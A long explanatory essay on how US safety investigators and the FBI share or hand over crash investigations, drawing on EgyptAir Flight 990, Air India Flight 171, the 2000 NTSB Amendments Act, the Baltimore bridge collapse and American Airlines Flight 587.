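On 31 October 1999, less than six months after the Senate hearing on Flight 800, EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed about 60 miles south of Nantucket, Massachusetts, killing all 217 people on board. The Boeing 767 was flying from New York to Cairo. The NTSB and the FBI were both involved again, but this time the NTSB was in charge, and its investigators were the ones who came to suspect a crime.

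### What the recorders captured

The flight was due to take ten hours, so it carried two crews. At EgyptAir the relief crew usually took over after three or four hours. But about 20 minutes after take-off, the relief first officer, Gamil Batouty, suggested taking the right-hand seat. The first officer on duty was surprised but gave him the seat. Six minutes later the captain left for the toilet, leaving Batouty alone at the controls. The times below come from the NTSB's report on the crash, *EgyptAir Flight 990, Boeing 767-366ER, SU-GAP, 60 Miles South of Nantucket, Massachusetts* (2002).

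| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:48:18 | The captain leaves the cockpit |
| 1:48:40 | Batouty says quietly, in Arabic, "I rely on God" |
| 1:49:45 | The autopilot disconnects, and the aircraft flies on almost level at 33,000 feet |
| 1:49:53 | The throttles move back to idle |
| 1:49:54 | The elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down, move nose-down and the dive begins |
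| 1:50:06 | The captain returns, asking "What's happening?" |
| 1:50:15 | Both elevators start to move back towards nose-up |
| 1:50:21 | The elevators split: the left one continues nose-up and the right one reverses |
| 1:50:21 to 1:50:23 | The levers that feed fuel to the engines move to "cutoff" |
| 1:50:24 to 1:50:27 | The throttles go fully forward and the speedbrakes come out. The captain asks whether Batouty shut the engines |
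| 1:50:31 to 1:50:37 | The captain repeatedly says "Pull with me" |

The recorders then lost power because the engines had stopped. Radar showed the aircraft falling to about 16,000 feet, climbing to about 25,000 and falling again. It hit the sea at about 1:52:30.

The voice recorder picked up no autopilot warning. The autopilot sounds one if it fails, but not if a pilot disconnects it by clicking the switch on the control yoke twice in quick succession. The throttles moved back more than twice as fast as the automatic system could have moved them, and further than it could have set them. The power came off a second before the nose dropped, so this was not a pilot's reaction to finding himself in a dive.

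The split elevators are the best evidence of what happened after the captain returned. The captain's control column works the left elevator and the first officer's works the right. The elevators normally move together, but a mechanism lets them separate if one pilot pushes while the other pulls hard enough. The NTSB concluded that the captain was pulling up while Batouty pushed down.

### The handoff that stopped

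Egypt could have run the investigation itself. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the international rules on investigating air accidents, assigns the investigation of a crash in international waters to the country where the aircraft is registered. On the day of the crash, Egypt asked the NTSB to investigate instead. Egypt appointed a representative to the investigation, and EgyptAir supplied a technical adviser.

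Navy underwater vehicles brought up the data recorder on 9 November and the voice recorder on 14 November. The next day James Hall, still the NTSB's chairman, told Freeh, the FBI's director, that someone might have crashed the aircraft deliberately. Annex 13 required him to do so, because investigators must alert the security authorities as soon as they suspect "unlawful interference". Hall explained this in a statement on 19 November, which the USIS Washington File, a US government news service, printed in *Air Safety Board Chief Criticizes US and Egyptian Media Coverage* (1999).

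Giving the FBI the lead was a separate step, and for a day it looked certain. On Monday, Hall said the NTSB was considering it, according to Salon's *Decoding EgyptAir* (1999). On Tuesday, Clinton administration officials told the Associated Press that the FBI was taking over, in a story News On 6 ran as *Sources* (1999). Egypt then protested that the evidence was too thin and asked for time to send more experts to help interpret the Arabic on the tape. By Thursday, its government was calling a criminal investigation a rush to judgement, according to Voice of America's *EGYPT AIR 990* (Simeone, 1999).

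On Friday Hall said that the NTSB, the FBI and the Egyptian authorities had agreed to do more work before they "could reach the threshold" for giving the FBI the lead. He quoted the NTSB's manual, under which a criminal investigation takes precedence in "obvious cases of sabotage, murder, or other crimes". The suspicion about Flight 990 therefore obliged the NTSB to inform the FBI, but not to give up the lead. Congress put a handoff rule into law a year later.

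Others gave a political explanation for why the NTSB kept the case. Murad Shawki, an Egyptian aviation safety official, told reporters that the two countries had reached a "political agreement" to leave it with the NTSB, according to OODA Loop's *EgyptAir Investigation to Stay With NTSB-Egypt*. The Middle East Forum (1999), an American think tank, wrote that President Clinton had blocked the handoff, reportedly at the request of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. That report is second-hand, but the NTSB had been ready to hand over the case on Tuesday, when its manual already contained the word "obvious", so Egypt's protest must have mattered a good deal.

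Egypt was also right to want a better translation. News organisations had widely quoted Batouty as saying "I made my decision now". The Los Angeles Times' *Official Suggests Flight 990 Downed by 'Deliberate Act'* reported that by Friday law enforcement sources disagreed about whether those words were on the tape. The quote does not appear in the NTSB's account of the final minutes. Translators first rendered the phrase he repeated as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a farewell, but later changed it to "I rely on God". EgyptAir and Egypt's aviation authority explained that Egyptians often say it when starting an everyday task.

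William Baker, who had led the FBI's investigation of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, told the newspaper that the bureau should not hurry. He mentioned Richard Jewell, the security guard whom the FBI had wrongly suspected of bombing the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. If the FBI had taken over that Tuesday, it would have done so while the newspapers were carrying a mistranslation and a doubtful quotation. The recorder data would still have justified suspicion, but the public would have had trouble telling the good evidence from the bad.

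### What the FBI's lead would have changed

Egyptians helped examine the evidence in the NTSB's investigation. Arabic speakers on the voice recorder group prepared the transcript. According to O'Callaghan's *Group Chairman's Aircraft Performance Study* (2000), an EgyptAir engineer and an official of the Egyptian authority belonged to the group that worked out the aircraft's motion. The NTSB's *Systems Group Chairman's Factual Report Addendum* (2000) lists members from EgyptAir and a consultant for the Egyptian authority in the group that took apart the elevator components.

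The FBI would have had little reason to give such access to the employer of its main suspect. It would still have needed Egypt's help, since Batouty's family, friends and colleagues were in Cairo. But Egypt would have had to negotiate for the access it already had under the NTSB.

The NTSB also published much more than a criminal investigator would have. On 19 November it released a second-by-second timeline of the dive. It later published a full English transcript of the voice recorder and put Egypt's own accident report in the public file, so anyone could compare Egypt's argument with the NTSB's. In the Flight 800 investigation, the FBI had objected even to a public discussion of the witnesses.

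The handoff would also have signaled to the public that officials suspected a crime. The Associated Press interpreted the expected takeover that way. Since investigators were focusing on one man, a procedural decision would have effectively attributed the crash to him in public, months before anyone had tested the plane's elevators.

The FBI also investigated, although the NTSB kept the lead. Its agents inspected the wreckage for signs of fire or explosion in the same hangar as the NTSB's staff, and tagged some pieces before accident investigators had recorded them all. The Middle East Forum reported that two agents and a psychologist had gone to Cairo with a team looking into the backgrounds of the pilots and passengers. On 13 December Hall and Freeh visited the salvage ship and briefed reporters together, according to USIS Washington File's *NTSB Hall's Statement on Egyptair Salvage Effort*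 (1999). Working together was easier than it would have been after a suspected bombing, because the most likely culprit was dead, so there was nobody to arrest.

### Could the elevators have failed?

Each side of a 767's elevator has three hydraulic actuators, so that one can fail without the pilots losing control. The NTSB and the parties considered many possible faults and ruled out all but four, each of which required two separate failures. The investigators then reproduced these four faults on a 767 on the ground and calculated how far the elevators would have moved at the speed Flight 990 was flying when the dive began.

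| Failure in the right elevator's controls | Right elevator, degrees nose-down | Left elevator, degrees nose-down |
|---|---|---|
| Two actuators disconnected | About 6 | No movement |
| Two actuators jammed | About 6 | About 4 |
| One jammed, one disconnected | About 6 | About 2.1 |
| A control cable both jammed and broken | 1.4 to 5.0 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| **Recorded on Flight 990** | **About 3.8** | **About 3.4** |

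In the first three cases, the two failed actuators overpower the third, and the right elevator goes to about 6 degrees and stays there. Flight 990's right elevator stopped well short of 6 degrees and later moved back up together with the left one. The cable failure is harder to rule out from the table. One version of it matched the first few seconds of the dive, but the recorded movements then diverged from it. Either pilot could also have controlled both elevators after a cable failure, and a pull of 50 to 100 pounds would have reversed the dive or slowed it sharply.

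Pilots from Boeing, EgyptAir, the FAA and the NTSB tried the three actuator failures in Boeing's simulator. A single pilot could recover the aircraft from either seat, even after waiting 20 seconds. On Flight 990 the elevators made no significant nose-up movement for 21 seconds after the dive began, and started to move only once the captain had returned.

EgyptAir objected that the simulator relied on Boeing's data, which were valid only up to Mach 0.91 (91 per cent of the speed of sound). The aircraft had reached about Mach 0.99. The simulator also stayed on the ground, so its pilots never felt the near-weightlessness of the real dive. These are reasonable doubts about the later part of the dive, but they do not apply to the start, when the aircraft was still at cruising speed and flight tests had confirmed the data. A failed elevator would have stopped where Flight 990's did only if the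 air had pushed back about 79 per cent harder than the data predicted.

EgyptAir also had physical evidence in the right elevator's linkages, where rivets had broken in opposite directions. The airline considered this consistent with two jammed actuators. The NTSB thought that the impact or the recovery had probably broken the rivets, but it admitted that it could not tell from the wreckage alone whether an actuator had jammed. The airline's suspicion had some basis, since Boeing reported broken rivets of the same kind on another 767 in March 2000, and the FAA later ordered airlines to check the whole fleet.

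One recovered actuator had a spring coil out of place. The coil's wire was 0.031 inches thick and the gap around it was 0.123 inches, so the coil had room to move. The NTSB also found none of the scratches that a jam usually leaves. EgyptAir suggested that one actuator might have failed earlier without anyone noticing, and a second just before the dive. But the earlier failure would have left the two elevators further out of line than they were, both before take-off and in the air.

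EgyptAir's other arguments were more mixed:

- **Autopilot trouble.** A captain who had flown the aircraft to Los Angeles the day before said the autopilot had behaved badly during the approach. The data recorder showed that he had selected a mode that could not follow the descent path he wanted.
- **Another aircraft or a missile.** Radar returns near the flight path raised the possibility that Batouty had dived to avoid something. The returns came from one radar station. Others covering the same area saw nothing there, and Air Force specialists traced the returns to interference from a radar in Maine.
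- **Teamwork.** EgyptAir thought the pilots were cooperating, and on the tape the captain does say "shut the engines", to which Batouty answers "It's shut". However, the fuel levers had moved more than five seconds earlier, and the captain had already asked in apparent surprise whether Batouty had shut the engines. His later words are hard to explain, but Batouty cannot have been obeying them.

The mechanical explanation's biggest weakness is that it covers only the elevators. A jammed actuator would not have pulled the throttles back or lifted the fuel levers out of their notches. EgyptAir's explanation therefore required both a fault that the data recorder missed and a pilot whose response made things worse.

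### A cause without a motive

In March 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to "the relief first officer's flight control inputs" but said it had not determined the reason for them. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *REPORT OF INVESTIGATION OF ACCIDENT* reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that the failure of two actuators was consistent with the aircraft's behaviour. The aviation journalist Learmount wrote that the two sides agreed only on the aircraft's flight path, and predicted that they would never agree on the rest.

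Some of that disagreement was about suicide, which the NTSB had not claimed. EgyptAir argued that Batouty had no motive, that he had left the cockpit door unlocked, and that a man who wanted to crash would have kept the power on and pushed harder. The NTSB found only that he moved the controls, and these arguments are much weaker against that finding.

The NTSB had looked for signs of Batouty's state of mind on the tape. It measured the pitch of both men's voices, which tends to rise under stress. The captain's rose by as much as 65 per cent when he was calling for help with the controls, while Batouty's never rose by more than 25 per cent. Batouty said "I rely on God" eleven times without speeding up much, and he did not answer when the captain asked what was happening. This is good evidence that the dive did not surprise him, but it does not show why he dived.

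Deliberate action by a pilot is difficult to classify. A bomb leaves marks on metal, but a pilot who means to crash has every right to be in the cockpit and uses the same controls as one who is confused or ill. In April 2000 the NTSB asked the FAA to require cockpit video cameras to show what pilots do with the controls. A camera might have settled who moved the fuel levers, but investigators would still have needed evidence from outside the aircraft to establish why.

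Detectives are better placed than safety investigators to look for a motive. After the first officer of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked out his captain and flew into the French Alps in March 2015, police searched his home. They found torn-up sick notes and a tablet on which he had looked up ways to kill himself. The evidence helped French safety investigators conclude that the crash was a suicide, and they made recommendations about pilots' mental health and medical confidentiality. The safety agency needed to know the motive to choose a remedy, since medical care might stop a suicidal pilot but would not stop one working for a terrorist group.

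Batouty was dead, so a criminal investigation could not have ended in his conviction. No defence lawyer would have cross-examined the translators, and no jury would have decided whether he acted willfully. The FBI could have looked for accomplices, and in November 1999 that was worth doing, although the Middle East Forum called the evidence of terrorism minimal and circumstantial. Without an accomplice to charge, the case would have ended in an official statement about a man who could not respond. As it was, Egypt at least got a technical argument that it could contest in public.

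### Air India Flight 171

The same problem arose again on 12 June 2025, when an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed just after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. A month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) reported that the fuel switches for both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" seconds after take-off. One pilot had asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other had replied that he had not. The bureau did not say which pilot had asked, or how the switches had moved.

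India kept the lead because the crash happened on its territory. The AAIB later stressed that its preliminary report was never meant to assign blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026). But reporting that two switches moved, without explaining why, was bound to cast suspicion on the pilots. Captain Sumeet Sabharwal's father has asked India's Supreme Court to supervise an independent investigation. A non-profit and a law student have filed similar petitions.

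The AAIB opposed them in July 2026, arguing that the law gives it sole authority and leaves no basis for a second inquiry (Yadav, *Air India crash report likely in Oct*). The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) reports that the bureau also said Indian law absolutely forbids giving the cockpit recordings to an outside committee or the public. The bureau also treats transcripts as confidential. Confidentiality protects the pilots' last words from becoming entertainment, but it also prevents the captain's family from checking the most important evidence about him. The NTSB had published the whole transcript from Flight 990, so Egypt could dispute it line by line.

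Investigators of the Air India AI-171 crash are looking at both mechanical and psychological factors as possible causes. The Indian government said in July that the manufacturer's checks of the fuel control switch had found nothing abnormal so far, according to *Air India AI-171 Crash* (Mehta, 2026). The AAIB has also carried out a "psychological autopsy", a study of a dead person's state of mind. It did not say whose in its court filing, according to The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). The Federation of Indian Pilots wants the bureau to consider an American firm's findings, and the government has told the court that the federation may submit them.

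A speaker interviewed by Zore (2026) in *AI 171 Crash* said many people felt that the AAIB was under pressure not to blame Boeing or General Electric, which made the engines. The remark shows that people suspected pressure, but it isn't evidence that there was any. EgyptAir had similarly accused the NTSB of relying too heavily on Boeing's data. The AAIB's investigation has drawn such complaints even though the airline's own country is leading it.

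The government had promised the court a draft of the final report, in a sealed envelope, in the first week of October 2026. On 18 November its lawyer said the investigation was in its final stages and asked for another two to three weeks to follow international procedures (Mohanty, 2026, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC*). The judges agreed. They had already decided to wait for the AAIB's findings before considering whether anyone else should investigate. The final report was still not public.

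## How does US law now hand an investigation from the safety board to the FBI?

The U.S. Congress' *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 2000* (2000) set a rule for handing an investigation from the NTSB to the FBI. It became law on 1 November 2000, ten weeks after the NTSB voted on the cause of Flight 800 and a year after EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed. The NTSB leads by default, but the Attorney General, who oversees the FBI as head of the Justice Department, can transfer the lead to the FBI. The U.S. Code now provides for three stages.

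| Stage | What starts it | Whose investigation has priority | What the NTSB must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | An air, rail, highway or pipeline accident that the NTSB investigates | The NTSB's | Let other federal agencies take part, but not in deciding the probable cause |
| Suspicion | A federal law enforcement agency suspects an intentional criminal act and notifies the NTSB | The NTSB's | Consult that agency and preserve evidence of the crime |
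| Handoff | The Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, and notifies the NTSB | The FBI's | Give up priority, though it may continue its own investigation |

### What each stage requires

The NTSB's default priority now clearly covers sabotage. In 1996 it was uncertain whether a bombed airliner counted as an "accident". The NTSB asked Congress to settle the point, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure drafted a definition that applies "regardless of whether the initiating event is accidental or otherwise". The NTSB therefore leads at first when an airliner explodes for unknown reasons.

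The NTSB has this priority only over other federal agencies. Hall, the NTSB's chairman, told senators in July 1999 that local authorities were conducting criminal investigations of the Bellingham pipeline fire and of an Amtrak collision in Illinois. His testimony appears in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2002). A rule about federal agencies could not have given the NTSB priority over a county prosecutor. In May 2024 Congress partly addressed this problem by requiring the NTSB and the states to give each other timely access to information about highway crashes, including for criminal cases.

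The suspicion stage requires very little evidence. Once the FBI tells the NTSB that it suspects a bomb, the NTSB keeps the lead but might have to let chemists swab a fuel tank before metallurgists clean it. The House committee's draft would have let any law enforcement agency trigger this duty to preserve evidence. The final text limits that power to federal agencies, so local police who suspect a crime have to persuade one to send the notice.

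Neither new paragraph covers cases where the NTSB is the first to suspect a crime, as it was with Flight 990. Annex 13 required Hall to alert the FBI then, but it applies only to aviation. An NTSB investigator who finds signs of sabotage on a railway has only the older, general duty to exchange appropriate information with other agencies in a timely manner.

To transfer an investigation to the FBI, the Attorney General must consult the NTSB's chairman but does not need the chairman's agreement. In November 1999 the NTSB could delay handing over the Flight 990 investigation while Egypt sent more experts. Under the Act, it would have to give up the lead as soon as the Attorney General's notice arrived.

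A handoff does not require strong evidence, because circumstances need only "reasonably indicate" that a crime "may" have caused the accident. The Attorney General's guidelines for FBI investigations at the time used a similar phrase, "reasonable indication", as the standard for opening a full criminal case. They put this standard well below probable cause in the criminal-law sense, but required specific facts rather than a hunch. The Act does not mention those guidelines, but if an Attorney General read it the same way, the FBI would need about as much evidence to take the lead from the NTSB as to open a full criminal case. The NTSB's manual had set a much stricter standard in 1999, giving criminal investigators precedence only in "obvious" cases.

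After a handoff, the NTSB can still examine wreckage, interview people and vote on a probable cause, but its investigation no longer has priority over the FBI's. Suppose divers recover a fuel pump. Before the handoff, the NTSB decides whether to cut it open. Afterwards, the FBI can insist on keeping it intact for a trial, and the NTSB may only be able to X-ray it.

### What the agencies asked for

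On 27 April 1999, the NTSB asked Congress for explicit priority in every accident it investigated, including cases of deliberate destruction, and cited Flight 800 as the reason. Hall assured the senators that the NTSB would continue to adapt how it handled evidence, interviews and public statements to the needs of a criminal case.

FBI officials defended their record that spring. Schiliro told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Flight 800 investigation was among the finest the bureau had ever done, and that disagreements were bound to arise in a case that large. He and Kerr wanted a written agreement on each agency's role.

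The handoff clause was a compromise between the NTSB and the FBI. Representative John Duncan, who managed the bill for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, described it to the House on 30 September 1999 as "carefully negotiated". The NTSB got priority by default, but the FBI's parent department could override that priority.

The House committee published the clause on 27 September 1999, almost five weeks before the Flight 990 crash, and the same words became law, so the crash cannot have shaped the wording. The following August, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation justified the bill with three other cases in *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000): the ValuJet and Fine Air crashes in Florida and a collision at a level crossing in Indiana. The committee complained that criminal inquiries had hindered the NTSB's work, that courts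 had stopped it from testing critical parts, and that investigators had been unable to interview vehicle operators.

The handoff clause does not address those complaints, because it deals with intentional crime, while prosecutors usually investigate a transport company for recklessness or false records. The two categories can overlap, since someone who knowingly signs a false maintenance record commits an intentional crime, and that record may help cause a crash. Congress did not say whether the clause covers such a case. It also did nothing to stop a judge from blocking a test or a lawyer from telling a witness to keep quiet.

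The House committee wanted the NTSB to have "full and immediate access" to whatever a parallel federal investigation found. That would have addressed the NTSB's main complaint about the Flight 800 witnesses, but the statute does not include it. The agencies still have only the older duty to exchange information, which did not stop the FBI from withholding the witness interviews.

### Agreements, training and access to wreckage

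Nine agencies and laboratories had already met at Calverton in early March 1999 to review the Flight 800 investigation. Kerr reported no sign of hostility, though three NTSB investigators criticised the FBI's conduct in testimony two months later. Participants recognised that the NTSB and the FBI needed a memorandum of understanding to define their roles and how they should work together.

The 2000 Act required the agencies to revise their 1977 agreement within a year. In December 2003, two years after that deadline, Congress gave them another year and told them to send the result to two of its committees. Congress still referred to the 1977 agreement, which suggests that the agencies had not yet replaced it.

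The 2003 order also followed a change in the law on helping victims' families, which is normally the NTSB's job after an air crash. An FBI web page archived in 2012 describes a 2004 federal plan under which the bureau coordinates this help when the disaster is a crime.

The FBI and the NTSB also agreed to train each other's staff from June 1999. The FBI's evidence teams, which had about 1,000 members across the country, would take NTSB courses on crash investigation, and NTSB investigators would attend the FBI's evidence training. Hughes had seen agents use a hammer and pliers on the wreckage, and training was a better remedy for that than any statute.

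Kerr also told the senators that the military had fired many missiles at aircraft but had rarely studied the damage as evidence, and that hardly anyone had examined the place where the shooter stood. The FBI was therefore planning to fire shoulder-launched missiles at aircraft structures, working with a Navy weapons centre and an Energy Department laboratory. Investigators could then compare the test damage with the wreckage if another airliner exploded near a coast.

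The NTSB's regulations now go further than the statute on access. Section 831.5 of title 49, in the version FindLaw lists as current in January 2025, gives the NTSB the "first right" to wreckage, information and witnesses. It also restates the agency's sole control over testing. Under the same section, other agencies are expected to coordinate with the NTSB's investigator-in-charge to avoid interfering.

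Under this rule, the NTSB's metallurgists at Calverton would have had a much stronger case for using their own cameras. But the section's exception for suspected crimes appears only in its sentence on priority, so it is unclear whether the FBI also gets the first right to wreckage and control of testing after a handoff. The FBI probably does, since a regulation cannot override the statute, but the two agencies could easily disagree about it.

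### What the law leaves open

Flight 800 would probably have met the Act's test within days, because the missile specialists' view of the early witness accounts would have been enough for an Attorney General to act on. The FBI's control of the wreckage would then have been lawful. That would have been some improvement, because everyone would have known who was in charge.

It would have helped much less that autumn, when evidence from the metal had begun to point away from an attack. The Act provides no procedure for returning the lead to the safety board when the suspicion weakens, and does not require the Attorney General to review the decision. Priority may return automatically when the FBI closes its case, but the FBI only suspended its Flight 800 inquiry and kept guarding the hangar afterwards.

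The law sets no deadline for the Attorney General's decision or for the FBI's investigation. Since May 2024, whenever a report takes more than two years, the NTSB has had to explain the delay to two congressional committees and update them every 90 days until the report is finished. The FBI has no similar duty under this section of the law, even if its control of the evidence delayed the report.

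The Act also does not specify who should speak to the public. The NTSB's regulations cover statements about its own investigations, and the FBI's archived page puts the bureau's public affairs officer in charge of the media after a criminal air disaster. Both rules work once officials have decided what kind of disaster it is, but until then either agency can call a press conference.

There is a good argument for leaving the threshold vague. In the first hours nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a bomb, and a fixed percentage would only give the agencies something else to dispute. But that doesn't justify the lack of a review date, which would require no estimate. Congress could, for example, have made each handoff expire after 60 days unless the Attorney General renewed it.

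The European Union's law on air accidents, Regulation 996/2010, settles more of this beforehand. Each member state must ensure that its safety investigators and judicial authorities agree in advance on access to the site, preserving evidence, sharing information and resolving conflicts. When prosecutors open a case, the safety investigator keeps custody of the recorders and the physical evidence. A test that might alter or destroy evidence needs the judicial authority's consent, but the investigator may go ahead if consent has not come within two weeks.

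That time limit would have been useful at Calverton. But the regulation does not eliminate rivalry, since national law may still let a prosecutor seize evidence, and the required arrangements do not have to cover public statements. Two days after Germanwings Flight 9525 crashed in 2015, a French prosecutor announced that the first officer appeared to have brought it down deliberately. The safety investigators' preliminary report came six weeks later.

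### September 11 and the Baltimore bridge

The cause of the four crashes on 11 September 2001 was plain, so there was little doubt about who should lead. The FBI investigated all four as crimes. The NTSB gave it technical help, including work on the flight recorders and reconstructions of the aircraft's paths, and left that material under the FBI's control. The NTSB had the authority to continue on its own but little reason to, and it issued no accident reports and determined no probable causes. The attacks are therefore a weak test of a rule meant for uncertain cases.

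The collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge was less clear-cut. On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power twice in four minutes and hit the bridge, killing six road workers. The FBI said that day it had no credible information pointing to terrorism, but its statement did not rule out other crimes.

The NTSB's statutory priority did not apply in Baltimore, because it excludes major marine casualties. The NTSB asked Congress to remove that exception in 1999. Hall supported the request by citing an amphibious tour boat that sank in Arkansas that May, killing 13 people. The Coast Guard had inspected the boat, then led the investigation and insisted on keeping the wreck. The House committee declined to change the law and told the two agencies to agree on clearer standards. The agencies divide the work under joint regulations and a memorandum. The NTSB's *Investigation Procedures*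 (2017) moved its marine rules into a separate subpart.

Criminal and safety investigators nonetheless worked on the *Dali* at the same time. FBI agents boarded it in April 2024, about three weeks after the crash. The Justice Department quoted an Environmental Protection Agency official as saying that the agency's criminal investigators had been among the first aboard. The NTSB continued its own inquiry and in November 2025 traced the first loss of power to a loose signal wire.

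A federal grand jury returned an indictment on 8 April 2026, and prosecutors unsealed it on 12 May. It brings 18 charges against two companies in the Synergy group, which operated the ship, and Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, a technical superintendent on shore, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Indicts Operator and Supervisor of Dali on Multiple Criminal Charges* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the crew were using a flushing pump to supply fuel to the generators, and that with the proper pumps the ship would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge.

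Synergy told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the allegations were inaccurate and that the crash was a maritime casualty, and Nair's lawyer said his client did not cause the crash. On the day of the unsealing, Maryland announced a final civil settlement of $2.25 billion with the ship's owner and operator, Riviera reported.

So both investigations could run for two years without either stopping the other. The wreckage was easier to share than in the Flight 800 case, since the ship was afloat and largely intact, and nobody was looking for a bomber. Sharing witnesses was harder. According to the Justice Department, the obstruction charges rest partly on Nair's statement to the NTSB that he did not know about the flushing pump.

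Prosecuting a witness for lying protects the NTSB's work, because false answers can mislead its engineers. An honest witness should have nothing to fear from such a charge, but a superintendent interviewed by the NTSB after the next collision cannot be sure which of his answers a prosecutor may later call false. That gives him one more reason to stay silent.

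## How was terrorism set aside so quickly after American Airlines Flight 587?

The 2000 Act was a year old when American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York. The Airbus A300 took off from Kennedy airport for Santo Domingo at 9:14 a.m. on 12 November 2001, two months and a day after the attacks on the World Trade Center. Less than two minutes later it hit the ground in Belle Harbor, a neighbourhood in Queens, killing all 260 people on board and five residents. Within about two hours the NTSB was leading the investigation, and officials were telling reporters that they had no evidence of terrorism.

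They were right about the crash, but for most of that day they had very little evidence of anything.

### The first six hours

President Bush learned of the crash from a note at 9:25. Tom Ridge, his homeland security adviser, then held a conference call with the Attorney General, the FBI director and other officials, according to the White House (2001) transcript of its midday briefing. The FAA closed the three big New York airports and a smaller one in Westchester County. The authorities closed the city's bridges and tunnels to incoming traffic for a couple of hours. CNN's *White House Press Briefing Addresses American Airlines Crash* (2001) reported at noon that officials had considered grounding flights nationwide but decided that the evidence did not justify it.

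| Time | Who spoke | What they said about the cause | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10:00 | The FAA | One advisory ruled out terrorism, and a later one left all options open | Lost radar contact and no distress call |
| About 10:15 | An unnamed US official | No indication of an attack, but nobody could rule one out | An unfinished review of recent intelligence |
| 12:08 | Ari Fleischer, White House press secretary | "Not ruled anything in, not ruled anything out" | No credible threats, normal radio calls, and reports that an engine had fallen off |
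| 12:30 | A senior FBI official | "Nothing" indicated terrorism | No recorder data, and several witnesses who described an explosion |
| 1:18 | Marion Blakey, head of the NTSB | All the information so far was that this was an accident | A flight recorder nobody had read, and a passenger list that staff were still checking |
| 3:24 | Rudolph Giuliani, mayor of New York | No evidence for any definitive conclusion | No intelligence of a wider attack, and mostly witnesses who had seen the aircraft break up without an explosion first |

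CNN's *Plane Crashes in Queens Neighborhood* (2001) broadcast the FAA's two advisories within minutes of each other. The FBI's view was just as unclear. In *Officials say no evidence of terrorism in NY crash*, Fournier (2001) reported for the Associated Press that the bureau believed there had been an explosion on board and was investigating whether it was an accident or sabotage. Fleischer said he had been told that no government official had made that claim. Soon afterwards, the FBI official in CNN's *Airline Officials Address Press on Queens Disaster* (2001) said the bureau knew of nothing to support it. On the same programme, Michael Goldfarb, a former FAA chief of staff, said it was premature either to discount terrorism or to assure people that the crash was an accident.

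Goldfarb was right, because none of the evidence in the table could distinguish a bomb from a mechanical failure. Flight 800's crew had sent no distress call either. The lack of threats was only weak evidence against an attack. If officials had begun with even odds and expected intelligence agencies to pick up a warning before half of all attacks, finding no warning would have lowered the probability of an attack from 50 per cent to 33.

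The wreckage was ambiguous too. In CNN's *American Airlines Flight 587 Crashes Into Queens Neighborhood After JFK Takeoff* (2001), Giuliani said he had seen from a helicopter what he took for a wing in Jamaica Bay. It was almost certainly the tail fin, which landed about a mile north of the main wreckage. The aircraft had therefore started to break up over the water, but a bomb could have caused that. Baggage checks did not rule out a suicide bombing either, because airlines had to match the bags on international flights to passengers on board but did not have to screen them, according to CNN.

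### What it meant that the NTSB led

Blakey told reporters that the NTSB was the lead agency "because all information we have currently is that this is an accident". A better reason was that under the 2000 Act the NTSB leads by default, even when nobody knows the cause. She could have said that the NTSB was in charge and that this was not evidence for or against terrorism.

Reporters treated the choice of lead agency as a clue to the cause. The anchor in CNN's *NTSB Press Conference; Flight Data Recorder Found* (2001) called it "a very clear sign from the government", and Fournier's law enforcement source interpreted it in much the same way. Only Fleischer resisted this interpretation. When a reporter asked him whether the NTSB's lead meant that officials believed it was an accident, he replied that he wanted to be very cautious about any conclusions. If people misread the NTSB's lead as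 a sign of an accident, a handoff to the FBI will sound like the announcement of an attack, as it had with EgyptAir Flight 990.

The FBI and the NTSB worked together much better than they had after Flight 800. The head of the FBI's New York office was at the scene by midday, and on 20 November the NTSB described the bureau as an active participant in its investigation. The FBI gave the NTSB its summaries of interviews with 141 witnesses. Nine days after the crash, the NTSB also began sending its own questionnaires, which eventually went to 355 people. In the Flight 800 investigation, it had questioned almost none of the witnesses itself.

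### "No evidence", "so far" and "ruled out"

When an official says there is "no evidence of an attack", the strength of that statement depends on how thoroughly investigators have searched. At 12:30 on 12 November, hardly anyone had searched. Adding "so far" doesn't change the claim, but it warns listeners that the search is unfinished. Saying that an attack has been excluded is a much stronger claim. It means that investigators have looked everywhere an attack would have left marks, or have found something that an attack cannot explain.

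Except in the first FAA advisory, officials made only the two weaker claims that day. By two o'clock an FBI official was adding "at this point" to the bureau's assurance, according to CNN's *American Airlines Flight 587 Crashes in New York* (2001). Except for Blakey, the named officials were careful, and most of the reassurance came from people who did not give their names. Fournier's *White House official doubts terrorism is involved* reports both Fleischer's cautious answers and an unnamed colleague's remark that "It's looking like it's not a terrorist attack."

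Headlines dropped the qualifications. The Irish Examiner's *White House* carried the headline "No indication of terrorism in crash", but reported that Fleischer considered it too early to rule terrorism out. Three days after the crash, DW's *Plane Crash Was an Accident* (2001) said investigators had "ruled out foul play", although the NTSB's George Black, whom it quoted, was describing only what was on the cockpit voice recorder.

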